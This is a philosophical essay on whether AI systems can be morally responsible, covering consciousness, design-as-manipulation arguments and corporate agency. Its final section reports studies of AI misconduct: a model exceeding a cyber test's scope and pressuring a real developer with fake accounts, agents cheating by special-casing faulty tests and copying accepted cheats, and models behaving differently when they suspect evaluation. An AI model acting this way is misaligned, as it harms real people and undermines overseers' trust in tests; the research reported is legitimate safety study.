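Bernáth defends the second step with an example. You blame someone for what she did. She agrees that you have good reason to be angry, sees that she should have acted differently and promises to do better, but she feels nothing. Bernáth thinks you would wonder whether blaming her had any point, since explaining what she did wrong would have been enough.

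That reaction is natural, but it may not support Bernáth's argument. The woman admits that she acted wrongly and that your anger is justified. You might stop blaming her because she has accepted the criticism, while still thinking she deserved it. People can also blame someone to get an admission, an apology or a change in behaviour, and she has offered at least some of these. If the deed was terrible, you might also want her to suffer, as Bernáth says, but someone can deserve criticism without deserving to suffer. Semler likewise says that a nonconscious agent could be praiseworthy, even though praise meant to make it happy would be out of place.

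Suffering isn't necessary for deterrence either. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that AI agents can respond to incentives because they pursue goals, whether or not failure feels like anything to them. But increasing the claims system's penalty for wrongful refusals would be closer to training a dog than to punishing a thief. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly argues that giving a machine a negative score or disconnecting it is not like punishing a person, so the people who build and run it must remain responsible. Véliz calls locking a robot in a cell "mere staging", because losing freedom is a punishment only for someone who values it. A machine that valued something could perhaps lose it without suffering, as a company loses money when it pays a fine.

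Some philosophers think that the benefits of blame could justify blaming machines. Bernáth reconstructs their reasoning from the work of Daniel Dennett and the legal theorist Jaap Hage. They think science can explain behaviour without mentioning experience, so experience can't make the difference between people and advanced machines. They conclude that we should decide whom to hold responsible by looking at the results. On this view, machines would be responsible if holding them responsible had good results, which it might.

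Bernáth objects that blaming machines because it is useful means rejecting the widespread moral conviction that consciousness matters in favor of a more controversial one, that the results of blaming someone determine whether they are responsible. When people ask whether someone is to blame for a fire, they look at what happened before it started, not at what blaming that person would achieve. Bernáth also doubts that anyone could predict the results of such a large change in morality. These are good objections, but they don't apply to Semler's argument that a nonconscious agent could meet the ordinary conditions for responsibility.

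### What psychopathy suggests

Psychopaths seem to be a real example of reasoning without moral feeling. Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with Robert Hare's checklist, whose traits include manipulativeness, impulsivity and a profound lack of empathy, remorse or guilt. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes psychopathy as a continuum with a threshold set by convention. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, compares psychopaths with AI agents and calls both "amoral calculators" because they can work out how to reach their goals but lack moral emotions.

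Véliz uses psychopaths to argue that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. Many are clever, but they have no moral convictions of their own, and Véliz agrees with philosophers who deny that they are full moral agents. Semler suggests two other explanations. Psychopaths may understand morality well but be bad moral agents. Or they may be less responsible because they are poor at governing themselves, which could impair their response to reasons of every kind.

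Comparing psychopaths with autistic people has not settled whether moral agency requires empathy. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people lack empathy but can still make moral judgements, so empathy isn't necessary. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is working out what others feel, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. On her account, psychopaths are good at the cognitive kind and poor at the affective kind, while autistic people show the reverse, so moral agency may require affective empathy. But psychopaths differ from other people in several ways, and the comparison can't show which difference matters.

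People diagnosed with psychopathy may not lack empathy. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, in The Common Reader, quotes the researcher Larsen, who says they perform just like everyone else in experiments on empathy. If that is right, they are a poor model for a machine that feels nothing.

Even if the traditional picture of psychopaths is accurate, psychopathy couldn't refute the consciousness requirement, though it could support it. If psychopaths deserve full blame, responsibility doesn't require guilt or compassion, but it might still require consciousness, because psychopaths feel pain, boredom and anger. If they don't deserve full blame because they lack moral emotions, Véliz's case becomes much stronger, since it is hard to see how something without any experiences could feel guilt.

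### If nobody can tell

If responsibility requires consciousness, people would need a way to detect it in machines. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) notes that different theories of consciousness imply different signs of it, and that it is unclear whether those signs mean the same thing in an AI system as in an animal. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living systems are conscious, according to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, though he allows that a future AI could be conscious if it were in some sense alive. Many philosophers disagree with him. In a 2020 survey cited in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, while 22% rejected it or leaned against it.

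People don't agree on what counts as consciousness. In the survey reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), only 53% of AI researchers said that consciousness requires subjective experience. The others must have meant something else by the word, perhaps something closer to access consciousness.

Behaviour provides some evidence about whether an AI system is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests checking whether a system's reports about itself fit what it does next. If it reports that a file confuses it, it should go on to act confused. But researchers have no confirmed case of a conscious AI system against which to calibrate such signs, whereas doctors can check a new blood test on patients they already know have the disease.

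Consciousness may not draw a sharp line either. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine an upgrade that gives a sophisticated but unfeeling system the faint sentience of a shrimp and changes nothing else. They think it would be absurd for this to turn the system from a mere thing into a full person. It would be just as strange if the claims system became blameworthy for its refusals because it could now feel a slight discomfort that had no effect on them. Véliz allows that moral agency might need more than minimal sensitivity to pain and pleasure, but then someone has to say how much is enough, and the line becomes blurred like the others.

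An investigator can often judge whether a system is responsible without settling whether responsibility requires consciousness. The fixed rules at stage 1 can't respond to moral reasons, so she can rule them out without asking whether they feel anything. Consciousness would decide the matter only for a system that had passed every other test. For such a system, behaviour might be no help, because a moral zombie does everything a conscious person would do. Two machines could refuse the same claim and give the same apology when only one of them was to blame, and nobody would know which one.

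## Can something made by others be responsible, as companies are said to be?

Even a machine that passed every test of ability might have an excuse that adults lack, because other people built it and decided what it would want. The philosopher Deborah Johnson starts from the fact that people make artefacts on purpose. Unlike a rock rolling downhill, the claims system carries out the plans of the designers who built it and the insurer that uses it. Johnson therefore calls computer systems moral entities, and thinks that anyone judging a wrongful refusal should examine the designer, the software and the user together.

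Johnson denies that computers are moral agents. She argues that they meet four of the five traditional conditions for moral agency but never intend to act, because an intention to act must arise from an agent's own freedom. In her view, once people have built a computer and put it to use, it behaves from necessity, as natural objects do. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also makes freedom the central issue, but notes that Johnson's argument depends on computers having no mental states. A machine that passed List's tests for beliefs and intentions would cast doubt on that assumption. Something made for other people's purposes can also have purposes of its own. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd, for example, and the dogs themselves want to circle the sheep.

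### Beth and the dean

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä make the argument harder to rebut by imagining a robot that is conscious, has emotions and can reflect on its own values. They still doubt that it would be responsible, because of how it acquired these abilities, and they support this with an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele.

Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many other things more than work, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it.

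Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds now match in every relevant respect. If Beth neglected a sick friend to finish a paper, it would seem unfair to blame her as much as we would blame Ann for doing the same. On Mele's account, Beth's new values are "compelled" because she can't shed them and didn't arrange to be in that position.

Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in much the same situation. A robot can learn a great deal after it leaves the factory, but an engineer has to give it a goal before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the goal is the reward that the robot tries to maximise. Unlike Beth, whose earlier values the brainwashers destroyed, a new robot has no values to destroy. But Mele thinks values can be compelled even when no earlier ones were destroyed, as they would be if a devil created a person with certain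 values permanently in place.

Courtenage reaches a similar conclusion by separating limits on what people can do from limits on what they can want. Frankfurt's Jones could not avoid stealing the car. Courtenage accepts that someone in that position can be to blame if he did what he genuinely wanted, but not if a manipulator made it impossible for him to want anything else. A covenant that reserves a university's buildings for education limits what the university can do, while the goal that engineers give a machine determines what it pursues. Courtenage argues that permission to revise its own procedures wouldn't free the stage 5 system, because the system would judge each revision by standards that came from its original design.

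In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015), Hew proposes a test for whether a system can deserve praise or blame. The test traces who or what supplied the system's rules, then who or what supplied that supplier, and so on. If every chain ends with people outside the system, the system deserves neither. A mousetrap fails at the first step. A program that learns fails at the second, because a person wrote the fixed program that makes the changes. Evolutionary programs fail too, because people specify how candidate solutions multiply and which ones survive. To have a chance of passing, a system would have to rewrite the rules by which it rewrites its rules, so that the chain led back to the system and never to an outsider.

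### Genes and upbringing

None of us chose our genes or our parents, so Hew's argument might imply that no one is responsible. Hew avoids this by counting a sane adult as one of the suppliers of her own rules. That gives the right answer, but Hew only stipulates it, and anyone defending a learning machine could stipulate the same about the machine.

Hakli and Mäkelä reply better, arguing that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a man who takes on the values of his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uneasy, reflects on what he has done, gives up almost everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing shaped him but left him able to reject its values. They find it hard to imagine the same story about a robot.

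But the mercenary didn't reject everything. He presumably still cared about suffering, or he would have had nothing to feel uneasy about, and he never chose to care. Most parents likewise couldn't stop loving their children if they tried. Hakli and Mäkelä say that a compelled value doesn't have to come from another agent, so evolution can apparently compel values just as an engineer can. If one compelled value is enough to excuse an agent, then nearly everyone is excused.

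Gudmunsen compares the robot with another of Mele's cases, which involves no brainwashing. In a world where earlier events determine everything, a goddess assembles a human zygote so that it will grow into a man who performs a particular act thirty years later, after careful thought. The man has an ordinary childhood and nobody tampers with him. Some philosophers say that he is responsible, because he doesn't differ in any relevant way from a man whose zygote formed by chance. Beth's case may seem so unfair because the dean overrode a person who already had views of her own, which doesn't happen when someone builds a machine. Mele's devil also creates someone from nothing, and it is much less obvious that the devil's creature has an excuse than that Beth does.

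*Group Responsibility and Historicism* describes the underlying dispute as one between structuralists, who think a person's responsibility for an act depends only on how her mind is structured when she performs it, and historicists, who think her earlier history matters too. Structuralists have to treat Beth like Ann. Historicists can excuse Beth, but they must then explain which histories excuse people and why an ordinary upbringing doesn't. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues that designed agents could be responsible on all the mainstream theories, although some of these theories would restrict the design much more than others.

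### How much does the design fix?

Courtenage accepts that the manipulation argument weakens as designs become less specific. If engineers build a robot to make people happy, give it a general definition of happiness, and leave it to learn the rest from the happy people it meets, they have settled so little about its behavior that it might be responsible for what it does. Courtenage suggests that there could be a threshold of influence below which a designed agent is free enough to be responsible, as people are despite their teachers' influence, but doesn't say where it lies.

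How general an agent's design is seems to matter less than whether the agent can come to reject the values behind a particular act for reasons it recognises. It need not be able to reject all its values at once. "Keep costs down" is a very general goal, and the insurer could build the stage 5 system around it without writing a single rule about floods or receipts. If families in temporary housing give up their appeals sooner, the system might learn to refuse them more often. Nobody would have designed that policy, but the system would have no basis for rejecting it, because it evaluates policies only by cost. The mercenary's upbringing was far more specific, yet he came to reject what it taught him.

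Gudmunsen's imaginary "Moral Decision Machine" could do well on moral questions and still lack this ability. It searches an enormous database for a person who faced a relevantly identical situation, and does what that person did. Gudmunsen thinks it would respond adequately to moral reasons, but it has no standpoint from which to conclude that the people in its database were wrong. Gudmunsen's thesis concludes that engineers could make an autonomous agent, but only if they designed it in a particular way.

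### Companies as agents

Companies are the best precedent for a responsible agent that isn't a human being. People create them for a purpose and write their rules, yet the public blames the oil company for a spill as well as the engineers on the rig. The philosopher Peter French argued that companies are moral agents because they have a "corporate internal decision structure", which consists of an organisation chart and policies for making decisions. When an insurer's board follows the company's procedures and votes to stop covering flood damage, the company has made a decision, whereas a clerk who shouts at a claimant may be acting only for herself.

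List and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed this idea into a theory of group agents. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) requires a group agent, like any intentional agent, to act towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs. Many groups don't qualify. Pedestrians who hurt one another in a stampede have no common goal, and two friends who carry a sofa downstairs together are still two agents.

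The philosopher Anthony Quinton objected that talk of a group's beliefs is always a metaphor. If someone says that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, they mean that all or most industrial workers are. List allows that this may be right about a class, but not about firms and states. Economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by treating them as agents with goals, and List thinks they couldn't explain it otherwise. We believe in physical forces for a similar reason, so in List's view we have provisional grounds for believing in group agents too.

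### Three members and two questions

Quinton's view also runs into a logical difficulty, because a group that reasons consistently can't always agree with most of its members. Let the insurer have a committee of three for difficult claims. It should pay a claim if the water came from a burst pipe (P) and the family reported the damage within thirty days (Q). The members' opinions are as follows:

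| | P: burst pipe | Q: reported in time | P and Q: pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict one another. Most members think the pipe burst, most think the family reported it in time, and most deny that both things are true. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the committee voted only on whether to pay, it would refuse, but it couldn't give the family a reason that most of its members accept. If it instead voted on each of the two claims and based its decision on the results, it would pay, although two of its three members think it shouldn't.

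The contradiction is possible because different people make up the two majorities. In a committee of three, two majorities must have at least one member in common, and here only Asha belongs to both. With three questions, nobody need belong to all three majorities. List gives the example of three judges who must decide whether a defendant did something, whether a contract prohibited it, and whether the contract was valid. The defendant is liable only if the answer to all three is yes. Each judge answers no to a different question, so each "yes" wins by two votes to one. A court that reasons from these majority answers will find the defendant liable, although every judge thinks he isn't. According to List, any democratic group that wants consistent views on connected questions will sometimes have to depart from the majority on one of them.

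So a group can have a judgement that none of its members share. This can't be enough to make the group responsible, because a spreadsheet could count the votes on P and Q and print the word "pay".

### What a responsible group needs

List and Pettit set further conditions for holding a group responsible. In List's version, two are the usual knowledge and control conditions. The third is moral agency, which means the group can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and can act on those judgements.

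A company can meet the condition of moral agency through its procedures, for instance by having an ethics committee that can block a new policy. Outsiders can then challenge the company with moral reasons and expect an answer. Pettit calls such a company "conversable". In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), he argues that companies routinely meet conditions much like these, and that a company can be fully fit to be held responsible even when its members have excuses.

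In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List applies the same conditions to machines and describes group agents as AI systems that run on social hardware, with people and procedures in place of circuits. List argues that if a company can be responsible, a machine can't be ruled out merely because it is electronic.

The stage 5 system could easily get the information it needs. It can read the whole file, remember similar claims and pay a surveyor to look at the kitchen, which is more than many clerks could do. It also has a good deal of control, since it can pay, refuse or ask for more evidence. Tests like List's could establish whether its own beliefs make the difference to what it decides. The insurer can switch it off, just as a regulator can close down an insurer.

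Moral agency is harder to build. The insurer could imitate an ethics committee by adding a program that checks each new procedure against a written code and blocks any that break it. But the members of a real committee can notice that a procedure harms families in temporary housing even though it satisfies the code, and conclude that the code is inadequate. List describes two ways to give a machine moral judgement. Engineers can program moral constraints directly, which makes the system easier to check but requires precise moral rules. Or they can train it on examples of good moral decisions, which may get closer to human judgement but makes its reliability harder to verify in advance. A system trained on examples might notice the harm to these families, but it might also just copy the people who supplied the examples.

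Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, accepts that states and other formal organisations can be moral agents, but says that current machines lack the necessary "reflexive autonomy", the ability to reflect on what they do and evaluate their reasons for doing it. A committee does this when it questions its own rules, but a program that only enforces those rules does not.

### The people inside

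Unlike the claims system, a company has people in it, and they are the ones who question its code of ethics. They know what it is like to lose a home, they may be ashamed of a policy, and they can lose their bonuses or jobs after a regulator fines the company.

Courtenage thinks the manipulation argument doesn't excuse companies, because founders design a company for a purpose but don't design the wills of its board members, who can rewrite its articles based on their own beliefs. A machine's users and developers can rewrite the machine, but they aren't parts of it, so their freedom doesn't make it free. Courtenage also reports the philosopher Stephanie Collins's view that a responsible agent needs a felt awareness that it will do wrong. Collins allows that a company can be responsible if it has members who can have this awareness.

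List considers the objection that companies respond to moral reasons only because their members do. He replies that the company as a whole must be able to respond, by whatever means, so a machine would only need a different mechanism. That may be true, but the difference in mechanism makes companies a much less useful precedent. Every company that has had to answer for a serious wrong had people in it who could understand what was wrong. The precedent therefore doesn't show that an agent could be responsible when nothing inside it understands or feels anything.

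List thinks that a company, as distinct from its members, has no experiences, because it lacks the dense internal feedback that scientists associate with consciousness in the brain. If List is right and companies are responsible, then a responsible agent need not itself be conscious. Someone who follows Collins could still insist that something inside the agent must be conscious.

In one respect, machines are more separate from people than companies are. A company can act only through its members, so its actions consist of theirs, whereas the designers of the claims system only helped to cause what it does. List compares designers to parents, who do much to shape their children but normally don't answer for what those children do as adults. But parents can stop answering for their children because the children become able to answer for themselves, and the comparison can't establish that a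 machine has reached that point.

The claims department as a whole may be a better candidate than its software. At the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) conference, David Storrs-Fox gave a talk on whether a group agent made up of people and AI systems could be blameworthy. Under List's conditions, it seems that such a group could be blameworthy. If the software gathers the facts and the staff can review and overturn its procedures, the department might be to blame for refusing a claim that no clerk saw.

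### Are only the members responsible?

Individualists deny that companies are responsible in their own right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* traces the dispute to a deeper one about whether facts about individuals can, in principle, explain everything that groups do. Hakli and Mäkelä, who take the individualist side, point out that members create a group agent for their own purposes, choose how it makes decisions, and knowingly carry out their parts of its actions. Even when the group's judgements differ from the members' own, this is by design, because the members want a group that reasons consistently. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that blaming the group itself would be unfair and that the members are ultimately responsible.

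List replies that a group's actions belong to the group, just as a person's actions belong to the person and not to her visual cortex. But a committee member, unlike a visual cortex, can object or resign. List allows that members are responsible for the parts they play as managers, directors or founders, but argues that their responsibility won't always add up to the group's.

The main example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company's safety standards were very poor, and one commentator wrote that a "disease of sloppiness" had infected it from top to bottom. But nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks holding the company responsible might have made up the difference, though he warns that wanting a culprit doesn't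 prove there is one.

An individualist can answer that the blame people deserve doesn't have to match the harm they cause. A driver who glances at her phone may kill four people or nobody, and she is equally careless either way. Likewise, dozens of slightly careless employees can together sink a ship without the company deserving any further blame.

A harder case follows the pattern of List's court. Suppose another ferry may sail only if the doors are shut, the load is safe and the weather is good enough. Three officers report separately, and the company's rule takes the majority answer to each question. Each officer answers no to a different question, so every question gets a majority yes. The ferry sails and sinks, although all three officers thought it shouldn't sail. If they knew the result of the vote, they ought to have protested. If they didn't, the person who wrote the rule may be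 to blame, unless the rule was sensible by the standards of the time. If it was, individualists would have to call the sinking an accident. List could say that the company was at fault for never checking whether its rule worked. That is plausible, but in most real companies checking the rules is somebody's job, so an individual could be at fault for that too.

List wants regulators to prevent such cases by licensing powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible. Autonomous AI systems in those settings would also need a licence, and could qualify by being fit to be held responsible themselves or by having legal representatives who took full responsibility for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on this proposal, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous when its quality can be checked in other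 ways. It also argues that transferring responsibility to a group can fill a gap only if there are independent reasons to hold that group responsible, so the individualists' objection would apply to this part of the proposal too.

Hakli and Mäkelä admit that their case against company responsibility doesn't fully carry over to robots. A company is always under its members' control, while a robot can eventually act without continuous human control, so they need the separate argument about manipulation. If they are right about companies, defenders of machine responsibility lose their best precedent, but a machine that could reject the values its makers gave it might still be responsible.

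## How do today's AI systems measure up to these criteria?

Experiments can show whether a system notices morally relevant facts, and whether it acts on them when that is inconvenient or when nobody seems to be watching. Researchers ran many such experiments in 2025 and 2026, mostly on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind the claims system at stage 4. No experiment can settle whether a machine must be conscious to deserve blame, or whether it has an excuse because engineers chose its values.

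### Noticing what matters

Most tests of moral judgement are much tidier than real cases. In a real claims file, the line about a baby sleeping in a damp room might be on page sixty. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests mainly check whether a model's verdicts match human ones on curated cases. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) add that these cases often highlight the morally relevant features, and that researchers seldom test whether a model can tell when it needs more information.

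In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested whether distractions change which moral features models identify. They gave 1,000 short moral cases to eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a list of every morally relevant feature. They then repeated the task with irrelevant material added, such as an emotional story about somebody else, extra details or an unrelated chat. A model that tracks the moral features should produce much the same list both times.

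To compare the lists, they used a program that turns a piece of text into a vector of 4,096 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means they point the same way. Lists for two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, because all moral talk is somewhat alike. Lists for the clean and cluttered versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. The clutter usually changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. A much smaller model scored close to or below the baseline in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

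Kilov and colleagues warn that a model could score perfectly by giving the same vague list every time. Their baseline partly guards against this, since such a model would score just as highly on unrelated cases. A bigger limitation is that Kilov and colleagues changed only details that shouldn't matter, while an agent that responds to reasons must also change its answer when something important changes. The claims system might ignore every distraction and still treat the family the same way whether or not the baby was there. All eight models only wrote lists, so the results can't show what any of them would do with a budget and a file to close.

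### Competence or imitation?

A model can give a good moral answer because it weighed the relevant considerations, or because it was trained on thousands of similar answers. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, addressed this problem in *Nature* in 2026. As co-author Joshua May explained to UAB Reporter (2026), they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May says many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of a newspaper's ethics columnist, but this is evidence only of performance.

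Haas and colleagues call the risk of mistaking imitation for reasoning the "facsimile problem". Testing models on familiar dilemmas can't easily rule out imitation, because the models have probably read both the dilemmas and the commentary on them. Training models to match users' beliefs has also made some of them favour answers that please people over true ones, according to *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases designed to prevent guessing, including one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother.

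They also want tests that vary relevant and irrelevant details together. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its judgement when the party is mentioned but not when only the day changes. This would fill the gap in the test with cluttered cases.

Some existing results suggest that models fall short of this standard. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave different and even opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. The format of a question is no reason to change a moral verdict. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. People's answers also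 shift with wording, so a little inconsistency is compatible with responsibility. But a claims handler who reversed her decision whenever she had to use a tick-box form would not be responding to the family's situation.

Cross-examination is another possible test. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) starts from the idea that each common type of argument has its own critical questions. If the claims system refuses to pay because it refused a similar claim last year, the insurer can ask what makes the two claims similar. An imitation of reasoning should fail when someone challenges its particular steps. This is a sensible test, but a model could pass it by having learned to imitate good replies, and many responsible adults could fail it because they argue badly.

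*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that LLM agents lack the prerequisites for coherent moral conduct. May also doubts that current systems are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be. There is fairly good evidence that leading models can name the relevant considerations in a short written case, but nobody has shown that those considerations produce the models' decisions.

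### Saying one thing and doing another

In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

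*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

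Fischer and Ravizza distinguish recognising a reason from acting on it, and the model seems to have recognised a reason not to attack without acting on it. A burglar who admits that burglary hurts people is no less guilty for having ignored that fact. But the model's admission may be weaker evidence than the burglar's, because the model may have considered the harm only when asked about it. The finding would be stronger evidence against the model if the harm had also appeared in its reasoning or internal activity just before it attacked.

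UK AISI has also measured how often models cheat in its cybersecurity tests, which it defines as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly forbid. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor read the records and may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. The Decoder reports that every frontier model in the analysis tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them. Most people have done both, and others usually hold them responsible when they make exceptions to rules they recognise.

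### Copying a teammate

An AI agent that follows a rule when working alone may break it when working with others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade them to get round the tests and told them to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task, so they always had an honest option. Agents that cheated wrote code that recognised the faulty test and gave the answer needed to pass it.

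The results for one model, gpt-5.6-luna, depended heavily on what an agent had seen. The figures come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
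| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Some agents also cheated without seeing an example. When given a sentence explaining that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such sentence.

Vaid compares this with research on people, who break rules more often after seeing signs that others have. Following the crowd doesn't normally make an adult less of a responsible agent. An employee who pads his expenses because a colleague's padded claim went through is still to blame, though perhaps less than the colleague. So the spread of cheating doesn't by itself show that the AI agents lack the abilities responsibility requires. It matters more whether they were responding sensibly to reasons.

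The agents partly treated an accepted cheat as permission. If the project has already accepted a cheat, that is some evidence that whoever runs it doesn't mind, and the agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Objections also influenced them. When the team record held one cheater's code without saying whether the system had accepted it, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. Permission can't explain why most agents copied a cheat after reading that an audit had penalised it. Vaid suggests that the record also showed them a way to pass when nothing honest would.

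Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those that had started with an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly vanished (39% against 32%). The model's weights were the same throughout, so the tendency seems to have depended mostly on the conversation. Anyone who wanted to blame "the agent" would have to say whether they meant the model or a session that had already ended.

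Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is the sort of reliability Howells-Whitaker and Lazar look for, but only on one kind of task. Vaid also cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Because nobody gets hurt when a program cheats on a coding exercise, the experiments test whether agents keep to a rule under pressure, but not whether they would do so for the sake of a victim.

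### Whose job is it?

Groups can also go wrong when each member leaves a problem to somebody else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight coders all running on the same model. In one task, both had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set the goals of catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less.

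No program could meet both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to decide how much of each goal to give up. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less for two less capable models. But in a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. It is hard to predict how a team will behave from how a single agent behaves, or from how the same team behaves on another task.

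Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out why single agents did better than teams. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they had found it. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. However, the researchers could not assign the behaviours at random, and on the news task the link was clear for only one model.

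People do the same thing. In bystander experiments by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, which Srinivasan and colleagues cite, people were less likely to help in an emergency if they thought others could. We would blame an engineer who saw that a program was missing dying patients and said nothing because the fault wasn't in her module. The agents have a better excuse, since developers train them to stay within their instructions, and Mythos 5 showed what can happen when an agent goes beyond them.

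The most helpful change was requiring the manager to name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file. Across the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, slightly more than the single agents' advantage of 24, although it worked unevenly for two of the models. Adding a written safety specification for the whole team raised the gain to 32 points and made it more reliable. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap with single agents, and neither did having agents review one another's work.

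The safety lead took on role responsibility, and it may have caught more cases only because catching them was its assigned task. The experiment would be better evidence of moral responsibility if an ordinary coder with no such assignment had regularly stepped in. All five models were also Anthropic's, so the effect may differ in other developers' models.

### Does conduct under test count?

Models can often tell that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness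 of a test to a real choice it made, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly says whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Other evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, but also work on openly available models in which such changes had at most a small effect on their answers. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when AISI and Anthropic examined them, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models knowing they were being evaluated. Suspecting a test also doesn't necessarily improve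 a model's conduct, since Mythos 5 attacked real people partly on the theory that they weren't real.

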